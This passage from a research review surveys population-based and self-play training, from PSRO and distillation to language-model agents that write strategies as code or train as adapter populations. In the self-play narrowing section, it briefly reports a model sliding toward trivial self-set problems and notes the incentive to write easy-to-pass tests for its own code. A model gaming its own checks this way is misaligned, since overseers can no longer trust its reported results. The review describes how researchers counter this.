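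They also tried a four-player version of Capture the Flag, where the network learned eight strategies, and trained attackers against the equilibrium after each round. By the sixth round, the best of six attackers could no longer gain anything. Attackers that started from random weights stopped finding improvements after about three rounds, when attackers that started from the population's early stages still could. Testing with only the randomly initialized attackers would therefore have suggested too early that the population was safe.

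Liu and colleagues can't say in advance which equilibrium the method will reach, and in two of the small games it did not reach the one with the highest total payoff. The size of the payoff table also limits the method, as it does in ordinary PSRO with many players. A network predicts the payoffs, but the solver still has to process them.

### Distillation between generations

Some developers only want the next agent to start from what the last one learned, and don't need to be able to call up old strategies. They train a population, pick its best agent, and train a new population that first copies that agent and then tries to surpass it.

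DeepMind did this in XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own landscapes and games, from finding an object to hide-and-seek. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the best agent of each generation taught the next and also joined the pool of other players. The first two generations earned rewards for achieving a goal, undoing it and achieving it again, which taught them to explore. Later generations trained on the real reward. The table shows scores on new tasks, relative to a reference score for each task.

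| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible for people too.

Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth to check whether a fresh start was worthwhile. The fifth overtook the fourth given the same training time. But the fifth generation also had a stronger player in its pool, so distillation may explain only part of its advantage.

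A teacher can need less training time than its student. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which used a later version of XLand, the teacher trained for one week and the student for four, and the student was still improving at the end.

### Football skills

In football, the teachers supplied skills instead of whole strategies. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained simulated players with 56 controllable joints. Separate experts first learned four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. The researchers distilled each expert into a network that couldn't see the drill's target, so that it learned dribbling in general, for example. They then trained 16 players in two-on-two matches, with a penalty for straying from a mixture of the four skills:

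KL(*π* ‖ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *β*<sub>*i*</sub> *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≤ KL(*π* ‖ *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>) + ln(1/*β*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *π* is the player's policy, *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of the skills and *β*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. The inequality holds for every skill, so when the weights are equal, a player that dribbles exactly like the dribbling network incurs a penalty of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, however little it resembles the other three. It can therefore switch from one skill to another instead of blending them. Measurements during play are consistent with this, as the players mostly moved as in the drill for following and shifted towards the other three skills when they kicked.

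Without the skills, players in two of three runs moved by rolling on the floor. In the third run, they learned to run but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. The final agent came from a second generation, which also stayed close to the best player of the first.

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simpler version to real robots about half a metre tall. They trained two teachers in simulation, one to get up from the ground and one to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down. The student then played earlier copies of itself while maximising

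(1 − *λ*) × expected reward − *λ* × KL(student ‖ teacher)

The weight *λ* rises towards 1 while the student's expected reward is below a set threshold, so the student mostly imitates. Above the threshold, *λ* falls to 0 and the student learns from reward alone, so it can surpass its teachers. The finished robot walked 181% faster than its standard scripted controller and got up in 63% less time. Students trained without teachers either rolled to the ball or, when the researchers penalised lying on the ground, got up and stood still.

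The teachers' influence may outlast the penalty. The finished robot varied its walk a lot but always got up in much the same way, and Haarnoja and colleagues think the earlier imitation could be why. They also chose the teacher for each state by hand, using the get-up teacher whenever the robot wasn't upright. Choosing by hand is easy when the skills apply in different situations, but two StarCraft strategies can both make sense in the same situation.

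### What each option keeps

| Option | What the developer stores | What may be lost | Who chooses the strategy in a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | one network per policy | nothing | a random draw before the match |
| Student that averages move by move | one network | the link between early and late moves | nobody; each move is a separate draw |
| NeuPL and NeuPL-JPSRO | one network and a list of names | details of old strategies, if the shared weights drift | the developer, or a random draw before the match |
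| NeuPL trained on random mixtures | the same | the Nash mixture's safety, when the network adapts | the network, starting from the user's belief |
| Distillation between generations | the latest agent, plus any old ones kept as opponents | strategies the latest agent has stopped using | the latest agent |

A student that remembers its own moves can also reproduce a mixture faithfully, as in the two-round rock-paper-scissors example. But a developer can't choose which strategy it plays, and being able to choose is useful for practising against a known opponent or finding which policy in a population has a weakness.

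## Populations of language-model agents

In PSRO and league training, each new policy is usually a neural network that learns the game through a very large number of matches. A language model's training data covers many games, so the model can write a playable strategy, as a program or a page of instructions, after seeing only the rules. Developers can also train language models against one another by reinforcement learning. Storing a full copy of the model for each agent takes a lot of memory, so the members of such a population may be small add-ons to one shared model.

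A language model can also choose every move itself, but Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found in *Game of Thoughts* that this can lead to poor and easily exploitable play.

### Strategies as code

Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning in PSRO with a language model that writes programs. They called the method LLM-PSRO and tested it on checkers in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025). In each round, they turned the Nash mixture into a program that picks one of the existing bots at random before a game. They gave the language model this program and the code of every bot in it, and asked for a bot that would beat the mixture. They then generated several candidates, played each one against the mixture 1,000 times, and kept the best.

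The experiment started with three bots and ran for five rounds, using the small model CodeLlama-7B. The original bots ended up with about a quarter of the weight in the Nash mixture, averaged over 20 runs. If all eight bots had been equally good, the original three would have had three-eighths. The new bots were therefore stronger, but not by much, and none of them played an opponent from outside the population.

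Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, developed the idea further at Google DeepMind and tested it against outside opponents. Their method, CSRO, works like this in a symmetric two-player game:

1. **Find the mixture.** As in PSRO, a solver computes it from the payoff table.
2. **Write the prompt.** It contains the rules, the inputs and outputs the program must have, and information about the opponents in the mixture. This can be their source code or a summary that a language model has written. To keep the prompt short, the researchers may include only the five opponents with the most weight.
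3. **Generate a program.** Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a program meant to beat the mixture.
4. **Refine it.** The program plays the mixture, and the score may lead to a rewrite.
5. **Add it to the population.** The researchers ran 20 rounds.

They compared three ways of handling the fourth step. The zero-shot version skips it and accepts the first program. Linear refinement applies only when a program loses to the mixture on average. The language model then receives the program and its score and tries again, up to ten times, until the program at least breaks even. The last version uses AlphaEvolve, which also rewrote PSRO's solvers, to evolve many candidate programs in parallel.

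Breaking even is an easy test to pass. When the mixture is an equilibrium, each of its programs already averages zero against it, so a copy of an old program would pass. Linear refinement therefore rejects bad programs but doesn't search for the best response.

### The test against 43 bots

The main test was rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 rounds, against 43 hand-written bots from international programming competitions. Some bots always play rock or follow a fixed sequence, while the strongest run many predictors at once and follow whichever is predicting well. The test measures how much an agent wins on average and how much it loses to the bot it does worst against. The last column is the difference between the two.

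| Method | Average winnings | Loss to worst opponent | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| CSRO, zero-shot, from summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, linear refinement, from source code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Regret minimizer trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

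CSRO scored far higher than neural PSRO, but neural PSRO is a weak baseline here. A player that moves at random would score about zero in every column, and neural PSRO did far worse, so its training evidently failed in this game. The regret minimizer is a better comparison. It won more on average than the best version of CSRO and lost less to its toughest opponent.

CSRO's advantage over the Gemma agent is that its programs take less compute to run. Gemma has to run 1,000 times per match, whereas a finished CSRO program needs no language model.

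AlphaEvolve is the most powerful of the three refinement methods but had the lowest average winnings. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to weak programs losing their weight in the equilibrium mixture, which leaves the search little incentive to exploit weak play. Among the CSRO versions, AlphaEvolve lost the least to its most damaging opponent, but this loss varied so much between the five runs that the difference from linear refinement could be chance.

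The researchers also left out all information about opponents. The resulting programs still won 135 points on average, but they lost 614 to their toughest opponent. Gemini's prior knowledge therefore seems to account for much of the average score, while the information about opponents seems to provide most of the protection against a bad loss. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably covered rock-paper-scissors strategies, but argue that the model still had to work out a reply to a particular mixture it had never seen.

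Source code wasn't always more useful than a summary. Without refinement, programs written from source code scored −54 in aggregate, compared with 63.5 for those written from summaries. The researchers suspect that it's too hard to work out a reply to so much code in one attempt.

Because the strategies are written as code, people can read them. The best single program averaged 238 points against the bots, which would have put it between second and third place in the competition. It runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice another's score gets 32 times the weight. The program also estimates how the opponent is predicting the program's moves, and plays the counter to the expected reply.

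In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, AlphaEvolve's programs won an average of 49.3 against three opponents and lost 4.4 to the strongest, an equilibrium player. Both results were better than those of the other two refinement methods. Equilibrium play won 39.8 on average, and neural PSRO won 13.3. But one of the other two opponents always calls and the other always folds, so the average mostly reflects how well an agent exploits very obvious habits. The researchers also don't know whether the method would work in a game like StarCraft, where the situation and the opponents' strategies may be too complex to fit in a prompt.

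### Larger tournaments of programs

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Each new program trains against all earlier ones. The programs became more robust in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. The convergence would fit the spinning-top model, in which there are few ways to play well, but the language model's tendencies could also explain it.

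*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to strategies of 500 to 1,700 lines of code. Champions join the pool of opponents, and the opponents hardest to beat get more weight, much as in prioritised fictitious self-play. The language model added whole algorithms that the starting programs didn't have, such as one that looks several steps ahead.

Because programs are easy to generate, these tournaments can be very large, and many of the entries may be near-copies. *RevengeBench* (2026) collected 14,891 strategy files that eight language models had written for six games. It grouped similar programs and kept only representatives of each group before choosing 40 strategies per game, so that large families wouldn't dominate the sample.

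### Strategies as weights

In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a population of language models in which four members set programming problems and four others solved them. The researchers call the setters teachers and the solvers students, but this is not distillation, because the setters don't provide answers for the solvers to imitate.

All eight share one frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each member is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter consists of two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, and the member uses

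*W* + *BA*<sup>T</sup>

apart from a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At the width of 32 used here, *A* and *B* together contain only 256,000. This method is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation, and it lets one copy of the large model serve the whole population.

A training step has four parts:

1. **Matchmaking.** The system pairs each setter with a solver, using prioritised fictitious self-play and favouring pairs with similar TrueSkill ratings.
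2. **Setting.** Each setter writes 72 problems based on short Python programs. A third ask for a program's output, a third for an input that would produce a given output, and a third for the program itself.
3. **Solving.** The solver attempts each problem eight times, and a computer runs the code to check the answers.
4. **Learning.** Both members update their adapters by reinforcement learning.

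A solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. A setter gets −1 for an invalid problem and 0 for one that the solver never solves. Otherwise its reward is the share of attempts that failed, so it does best with problems that the solver rarely solves. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the setter gets 0.875, and if all eight succeed, it gets 0.

Every ten steps, the system also replaces the lowest-ranked setter and the lowest-ranked solver, as in population-based training. The ranking subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so members with few results rank lower.

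### Mutating and merging adapters

The replacement comes from one or two highly ranked parents. With one parent, the system makes a mutated copy in one of four ways. It can add random noise to the whole adapter or to a random third of its layers. It can also split the adapter's effect into 32 components and either slightly alter their strengths and directions or delete some of them.

With two parents, the system merges their adapters. It may take each layer from one parent or the other, or combine the strongest components of one with components of the other. It may also drop 70% of the numbers in each adapter at random, scale up the rest to compensate, and average the two. The fourth method moves from the first parent to the second and often continues past it:

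*A*<sub>child</sub> = *A*<sub>1</sub> + *η*(*A*<sub>2</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>), with *η* between 1 and 1.5

If a number is 2 in the first parent and 4 in the second, the child's value is between 4 and 5. The same rule applies to *B*.

All eight operations take seconds. In separate tests, children recovered to about their parents' level within 10 to 20 further training steps, but replacement happens every ten steps, so a child may still be recovering when the next round begins. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues merged two parents trained on different types of problem, the child kept both skills.

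### What the population gained

The baseline was Absolute Zero, a method in which a single adapter sets its own problems and solves them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the population's members averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for Absolute Zero. They averaged 38.2% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.1% for Absolute Zero, although no member had trained on mathematics problems.

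Each adapter received as much training as the single agent, so the population received eight times as much. Because the adapters share the large model's computation, the run took only 1.31 times as long on the same hardware, about 80 hours instead of 61. But the single agent never got eight times as many attempts and updates, so the test doesn't show that a population is the best use of that extra training.

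An appendix to *PopuLoRA* includes a more revealing comparison, with only one setter and one solver. The last two rows show the solvers' scores.

| | LiveCodeBench | Mathematics | All ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 14.3 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Single agent | 16.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One setter and one solver | 17.3 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four setters and four solvers | 27.4 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

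The single agent's mathematics score is 37.1 in the appendix but 34.1 in the main text, and the higher figure narrows the population's lead. More importantly, one pair did as well overall as four pairs. The four pairs were much better on LiveCodeBench but slightly worse at mathematics. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles was the main cause of the improvement.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of replacement either. Replacement may even have limited the population's variety. If four adapters copied one another at random, they would all share an ancestor after an average of nine replacements, and each role had about 20 replacements. In the end, all eight members scored between 26.9% and 27.5% on LiveCodeBench.

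### Why self-play narrows

When language models set their own problems, the model that writes the problems also determines what there is to learn, which may be very little. In chess, by contrast, the rules define a win, and a stronger opponent automatically makes the game harder.

In *PopuLoRA*, a single agent trained on problems it wrote itself. These became shorter and simpler until, by step 100, some involved a program that only multiplied a number by three. The agent solved nearly every problem it wrote. Training rewarded the same weights for writing valid problems and for solving them, and trivial programs made both easier. In the population, solvers' success rates fell when setters found harder problems and rose as solvers learned to solve them.

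A model that writes both code and the tests for it has a similar incentive to write tests that are easy to pass. The self-play experiment in *Code-A1* (2026) reduced this risk by hiding the code from the model while it wrote the tests, but tests written this way can't target the weaknesses of a particular program. Code-A1's own method trains a separate model to write the tests and lets that model see the code.

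Separating the roles doesn't always prevent narrowing. In R-Zero, a method from 2025, a setter and a solver start as copies of the same model and take turns training. No program checks the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *s* is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the setter earns

min(*s*, 1 − *s*)

which is highest when exactly half of the attempts agree. A penalty discourages questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch.

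Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9. The penalty for repetition kept falling, so the questions seemed to be getting more varied. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

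Li and colleagues call this a diversity illusion and describe two forms. In a local illusion, the questions within a batch differ, but the setter keeps returning to questions from earlier rounds because the penalty doesn't cover them. This resembles an agent that trains only against its latest opponent and cycles through the same strategies. In a surface illusion, the questions are worded differently but require the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits by their legs can become one about vehicles and their wheels, with the same equations.

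R-Diverse has a remedy for each. To detect repeated reasoning, a language model translates every question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model converts the programs into lists of numbers that can be compared. To discourage a return to old questions, R-Diverse keeps a memory of them and penalises new ones by

½ max(0, *m* − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *a* − 0.25)

where *m* is the new question's similarity to the closest old one and *a* is its average similarity to all of them. If *m* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.35, the penalty is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, which helps it retain earlier skills.

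With these changes, the model improved in every round and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. The questions also kept getting harder, since the first-round solver correctly answered 55% of the first round's questions but only 41% of the fifth's. R-Diverse slowed the narrowing but did not end it, as GPT-4o still classified 53% of the last round's questions as repeats.

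A test drawn from the same training loop can also make narrowing look like progress. In early experiments in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model trained on its own tasks improved on the loop's own test questions, but most of the gain came from getting used to how they were asked. The researchers then built a separate exam of 889 questions and ran three copies of the experiment. The starting model answered none of the questions correctly, and after three generations the copies answered 67, 83 and 59 correctly. Across the copies, the third generation gained 103 correct answers but lost 66 that the second had got right, so forgetting cancelled nearly two-thirds of the gains.

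### Turning many strategies into one

Strategies are easy to combine when they are programs. The mixture program in LLM-PSRO calls the original bots unchanged, so it plays exactly the mixture in the payoff table. The best rock-paper-scissors program from CSRO chooses among its 32 predictors during the match.

A language model can also summarise strategies written in ordinary language. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent per player write instructions for playing a game or negotiating. In each round, the model summarised all the instructions an opponent had written so far, and the agent wrote new instructions in response. After four rounds, a summary of the agent's own instructions became its final strategy, with no change to the model's weights.

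The tests covered 13 games and negotiations. The table shows each strategy's average result against the other methods and its worst result against an attacker that rewrote its own instructions over ten rounds. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Average result | Worst result against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Reasoning about the opponent | 0.527 | 0.369 |
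| Replying only to the latest strategy | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Replying to summaries | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Summaries barely changed the average result but made the strategies harder to exploit. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that used summaries did worse, averaging 0.500 compared with 0.899 for agents that replied only to the latest strategy. The agents without summaries quickly learned always to defect, which is the equilibrium. A summary carries over earlier strategies even when a later one is simply better.

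A summary may also fail to preserve a mixture of strategies. Condensing "always rock" and "always paper" into "rock or paper at random" causes the same averaging problem as distillation.

Merged adapters keep everything in the weights, but *PopuLoRA* uses merging only to create new members of the population. Training ends with eight adapters, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues give no rule for choosing one. They report the best adapter on each benchmark but note that nobody could pick it without first seeing the test results.

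Self-play can also produce training data for a single model. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its three roles are all based on one model, so it is not a population in the usual sense. One, the examiner, searches for facts and builds a question from them. Another, the student, must answer the question without knowing how the examiner built it. Developers normally discard the examiner's search history, but it is almost a worked solution because it runs from the answer back to the question.

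In π-Play, a teacher receives this history, which gives it more information than the student has. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, so it's no more capable than the student. The student learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation and also earns a reward for each correct answer.

A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9% over seven question-answering benchmarks without the teacher and 39.6% with it. The average was 37.7% when the teacher was given only the correct answer and 39.0% when it was given half of the search history, so the useful information was in the search steps rather than the answer.

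Zhang and colleagues say that one round of π-Play matches or surpasses three rounds of Dr. Zero, an earlier self-play method, but this was true of only one of their three models and nearly true of another. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 36.4% after one round of π-Play, compared with 39.3% after three rounds of Dr. Zero, and π-Play did not overtake Dr. Zero until its third round. Gains were smaller late in training, and one model's score stopped rising after the second round.

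## When a population does better than one agent playing itself

In *PopuLoRA*, one setter and one solver did as well overall as four of each. In AlphaStar's short experiments, plain self-play came within 21 Elo points of a mix of current and past opponents. Training extra agents takes a lot of compute, so it matters how far a single agent can get by playing itself. In recent work, single agents have gotten much further this way than before.

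### Self-play that doesn't go in circles

The agent in the first rock-paper-scissors example cycled because it moved all the way to a best response each time. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO take small steps instead, each of which makes actions that did better than expected a little more likely. Small steps alone don't stop the cycling, but small steps combined with a penalty for predictable play can. Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method from 2023, has both. Each update picks the policy *π* that maximises

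Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*(*a*) *q*(*a*) − *α* KL(*π* ‖ *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>old</sub>)

Here *q*(*a*) is the average payoff of action *a* against the current opponent, *π*<sub>old</sub> is the policy before the update, and *ρ* is a fixed reference policy, usually one that plays every action equally often. The number *α* sets how strongly the update pulls the policy toward *ρ*, and *η* sets how far the policy can move in one update.

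Suppose an agent starts by playing rock 80% of the time and trains against itself with *α* and *η* both equal to 1.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 42% | 39% | 19% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 34% | 41% | 25% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 31% | 36% | 33% | 0.05 |

After ten updates, exploitability is below 0.01, and the agent needs no stored opponents. Without the pull towards the reference, the policy spirals outwards. But if the equilibrium isn't an even mixture, as when rock beats scissors for 2 points, a pull with a fixed *α* keeps the policy away from it, so developers usually reduce *α* during training. PPO roughly matches both penalties with a bonus for randomness and a limit on how much one update can change the policy.

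*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such generic methods could replace the specialised ones. It compared PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third policy-gradient method with PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, a regret-based method called ESCHER, and R-NaD, developed for the board game Stratego. The five games were a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each has between 6 and 27 million decision situations, few enough to compute exploitability exactly, so the results don't depend on the strength of a trained attacker.

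For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three runs each, then ran each of the best five ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with little difference among them. PSRO and ESCHER mostly did much worse, though PSRO found an exact equilibrium of one Hex game in some runs. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD occasionally matched the generic methods. The table shows PPO's average result in direct matches, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

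| Game | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hidden Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Hidden Hex, lost turns | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe, lost turns | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In the "lost turns" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again.

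This is strong evidence against using PSRO by default in small zero-sum games, but Rudolph and colleagues describe its limits. Four of the games are very similar. The comparison includes only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary experiments suggested that every method was still improving after 10 million steps, and a short run probably disadvantages PSRO most, because it has to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem in each round. The comparison also didn't include a league.

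### Superhuman play without a league

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. An earlier project used millions of dollars' worth of computing but didn't reach the level of the best players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that cost a few thousand dollars to train and played well above that level.

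Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both trained by self-play. The researchers began with a strong pull towards random play and large updates, then reduced both as the agent improved. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable and often easy to exploit, and it had little capacity left to learn.

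Self-play took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Training a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces took another four days on four chips, bringing the total to about 3,100 chip-hours. During a match, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, simulates how the game might continue after each possible move, and updates its policy once more for that position only. This search makes it stronger, so its results don't measure what self-play achieves alone.

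In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the agent wouldn't adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned a bonus for each win or draw. The match tested repeated play much better than AlphaStar's anonymous games on Battle.net did. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

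Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, had similar success in a real-time strategy game, where one might expect a league to be most useful. Generals.io players expand across a grid and see only the cells next to their own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four chips, always against its current self and with a reward based only on winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games to find a reliable weakness but won only 26% of them.

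An earlier agent for the game had learned from human games, hand-designed rewards and a population of three. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against it and lost the other because of a connection failure. The two agents also differ in their networks and amount of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the population.

The version that played against people used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 updates. After the early part of training, this average was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights. Straka and colleagues suspect that it retains responses to opponents that the agent no longer meets in self-play. If they are right, averaging provides some of the benefit of keeping old checkpoints, with almost no extra computation. They didn't train a league for comparison, so it's unclear how much stronger one would have made the agent.

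### Trained attackers in Go

Matches against people can miss serious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play and is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the best-known demonstration that such a program can still be exploited, describes an attacker that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and won 97% of its games, even though the attacker loses to amateurs. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo's network wrongly rates as safe. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

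The ring shape is easy to explain to a beginner, so retraining seemed likely to fix the problem. KataGo's developers started a small share of self-play games from positions that the attack produces, and the program soon stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move.

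| Defence | Successful attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (December 2023) | a trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more practice (May 2024) | a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | a ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | a long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
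| A different type of network, trained from scratch | a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence made attacks harder. The attacker that used the long, thin ring, for instance, won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. But no defence stopped an attacker trained specifically against it, and these attackers needed relatively little computing. The one that used the two-stone trick needed 6% as much as its target, and the one that used the long, thin ring needed less than 5%.

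The nine-round defence resembles a small league with one exploiter at a time. In each round, a new attacker trained against the latest program, and the program then played 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds but lost to new versions of the ring attack. Each attacker had started from the previous one, and all of them used rings, so the program had trained against little variety. AlphaStar's developers reset their exploiters to avoid this loss of variety.

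Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or a method like R-NaD might discover and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they didn't test either, so their results are no evidence that a population would have removed them. The results are still good evidence that self-play can leave large weaknesses in a superhuman agent. The newest network in the tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how robust KataGo is now.

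Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent could have similar weaknesses, since KataGo also played far better than humans when researchers found the first attack on it. Rudolph and colleagues' calculations cover every possible attacker, but only in much smaller games.

### Racing against unfamiliar opponents

Drone racing provides more direct evidence for a population. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fly small drones around a course at up to 22 metres per second. Racers compete to finish first, but all of them lose if they crash into one another, so the game isn't zero-sum. The researchers compared four choices of training opponents:

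- **None.** The agent learned to fly the course alone.
- **Other learners.** Four agents trained together.
- **Its own checkpoints.** This is fictitious self-play.
- **A league.** The agent faced its own checkpoints and a fixed pool of agents trained in the first two ways.

Agents that had trained together hardly ever collided because they had settled on different lines through the gates, but this failed with other partners. When four copies of one such agent raced, they completed only about 60% of the course on average. Copies of the league agent completed about 90%, as did copies of the agent trained only against its own checkpoints. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, the league agent completed 56%, more than the checkpoint-trained agent.

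The researchers also ran 64,000 simulated races among agents from all the methods. The league agent had the highest completion rate, and its average lap took 4.96 seconds, compared with 4.93 for agents that had trained alone. Agents trained on checkpoints took 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of their races, so the league's extra opponents improved both safety and speed over checkpoint training. Many opponents in this test came from the same two training methods as the league's fixed pool, so they weren't entirely unfamiliar. Agents that had trained alone finished first most often, despite failing to complete most of their races, so training alone may be the better choice if only first place counts.

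The agents faced a harder test when they raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, on a real course, because they hadn't trained with people. The league agent finished all five one-on-one races, while Schaepper completed an average of 53% of the course. When he raced three drones at once, they completed an average of 92% of the course and he completed 58%.

### Cooperating with strangers

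The drones' agreed lines are a private convention. In a purely cooperative game, such conventions can make an agent play very badly with anyone else, as with the two drivers who learned to keep to different sides of a narrow road. Researchers therefore also measure cross-play, the score that agents from separate runs get when they play together.

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a population to prevent this. The developer trains several teams by self-play from different random seeds and keeps early checkpoints as well as the finished agents. One new agent then trains with partners from this frozen pool. Because the partners differ in skill and conventions, the agent has to respond to what each partner does.

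The quality of the pool limits how well the method works, and it hasn't worked well on harder tasks. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, next to those of a very different approach. The averages below cover six kitchens.

| Method | Paired with a copy | Paired with an agent from another run |
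|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Agents trained with fictitious co-play did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with self-play, but their low scores when paired with copies of themselves suggest that they hadn't learned the task well.

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, question whether varied partners are necessary. They used HeMAC, a game in which two observers spot moving targets for two drones to catch. In ordinary training, each agent learned alongside the same three teammates. In rotation training, each role had three policies, trained with different algorithms, and the line-up changed every episode. The researchers then replaced one agent at a time with a policy that neither group had met. The rotation group averaged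 174.5 points and the ordinary group 129.4, but LeRoy and Kolb do not consider the difference statistically significant. Rotation also took 9 million training steps instead of 3 million.

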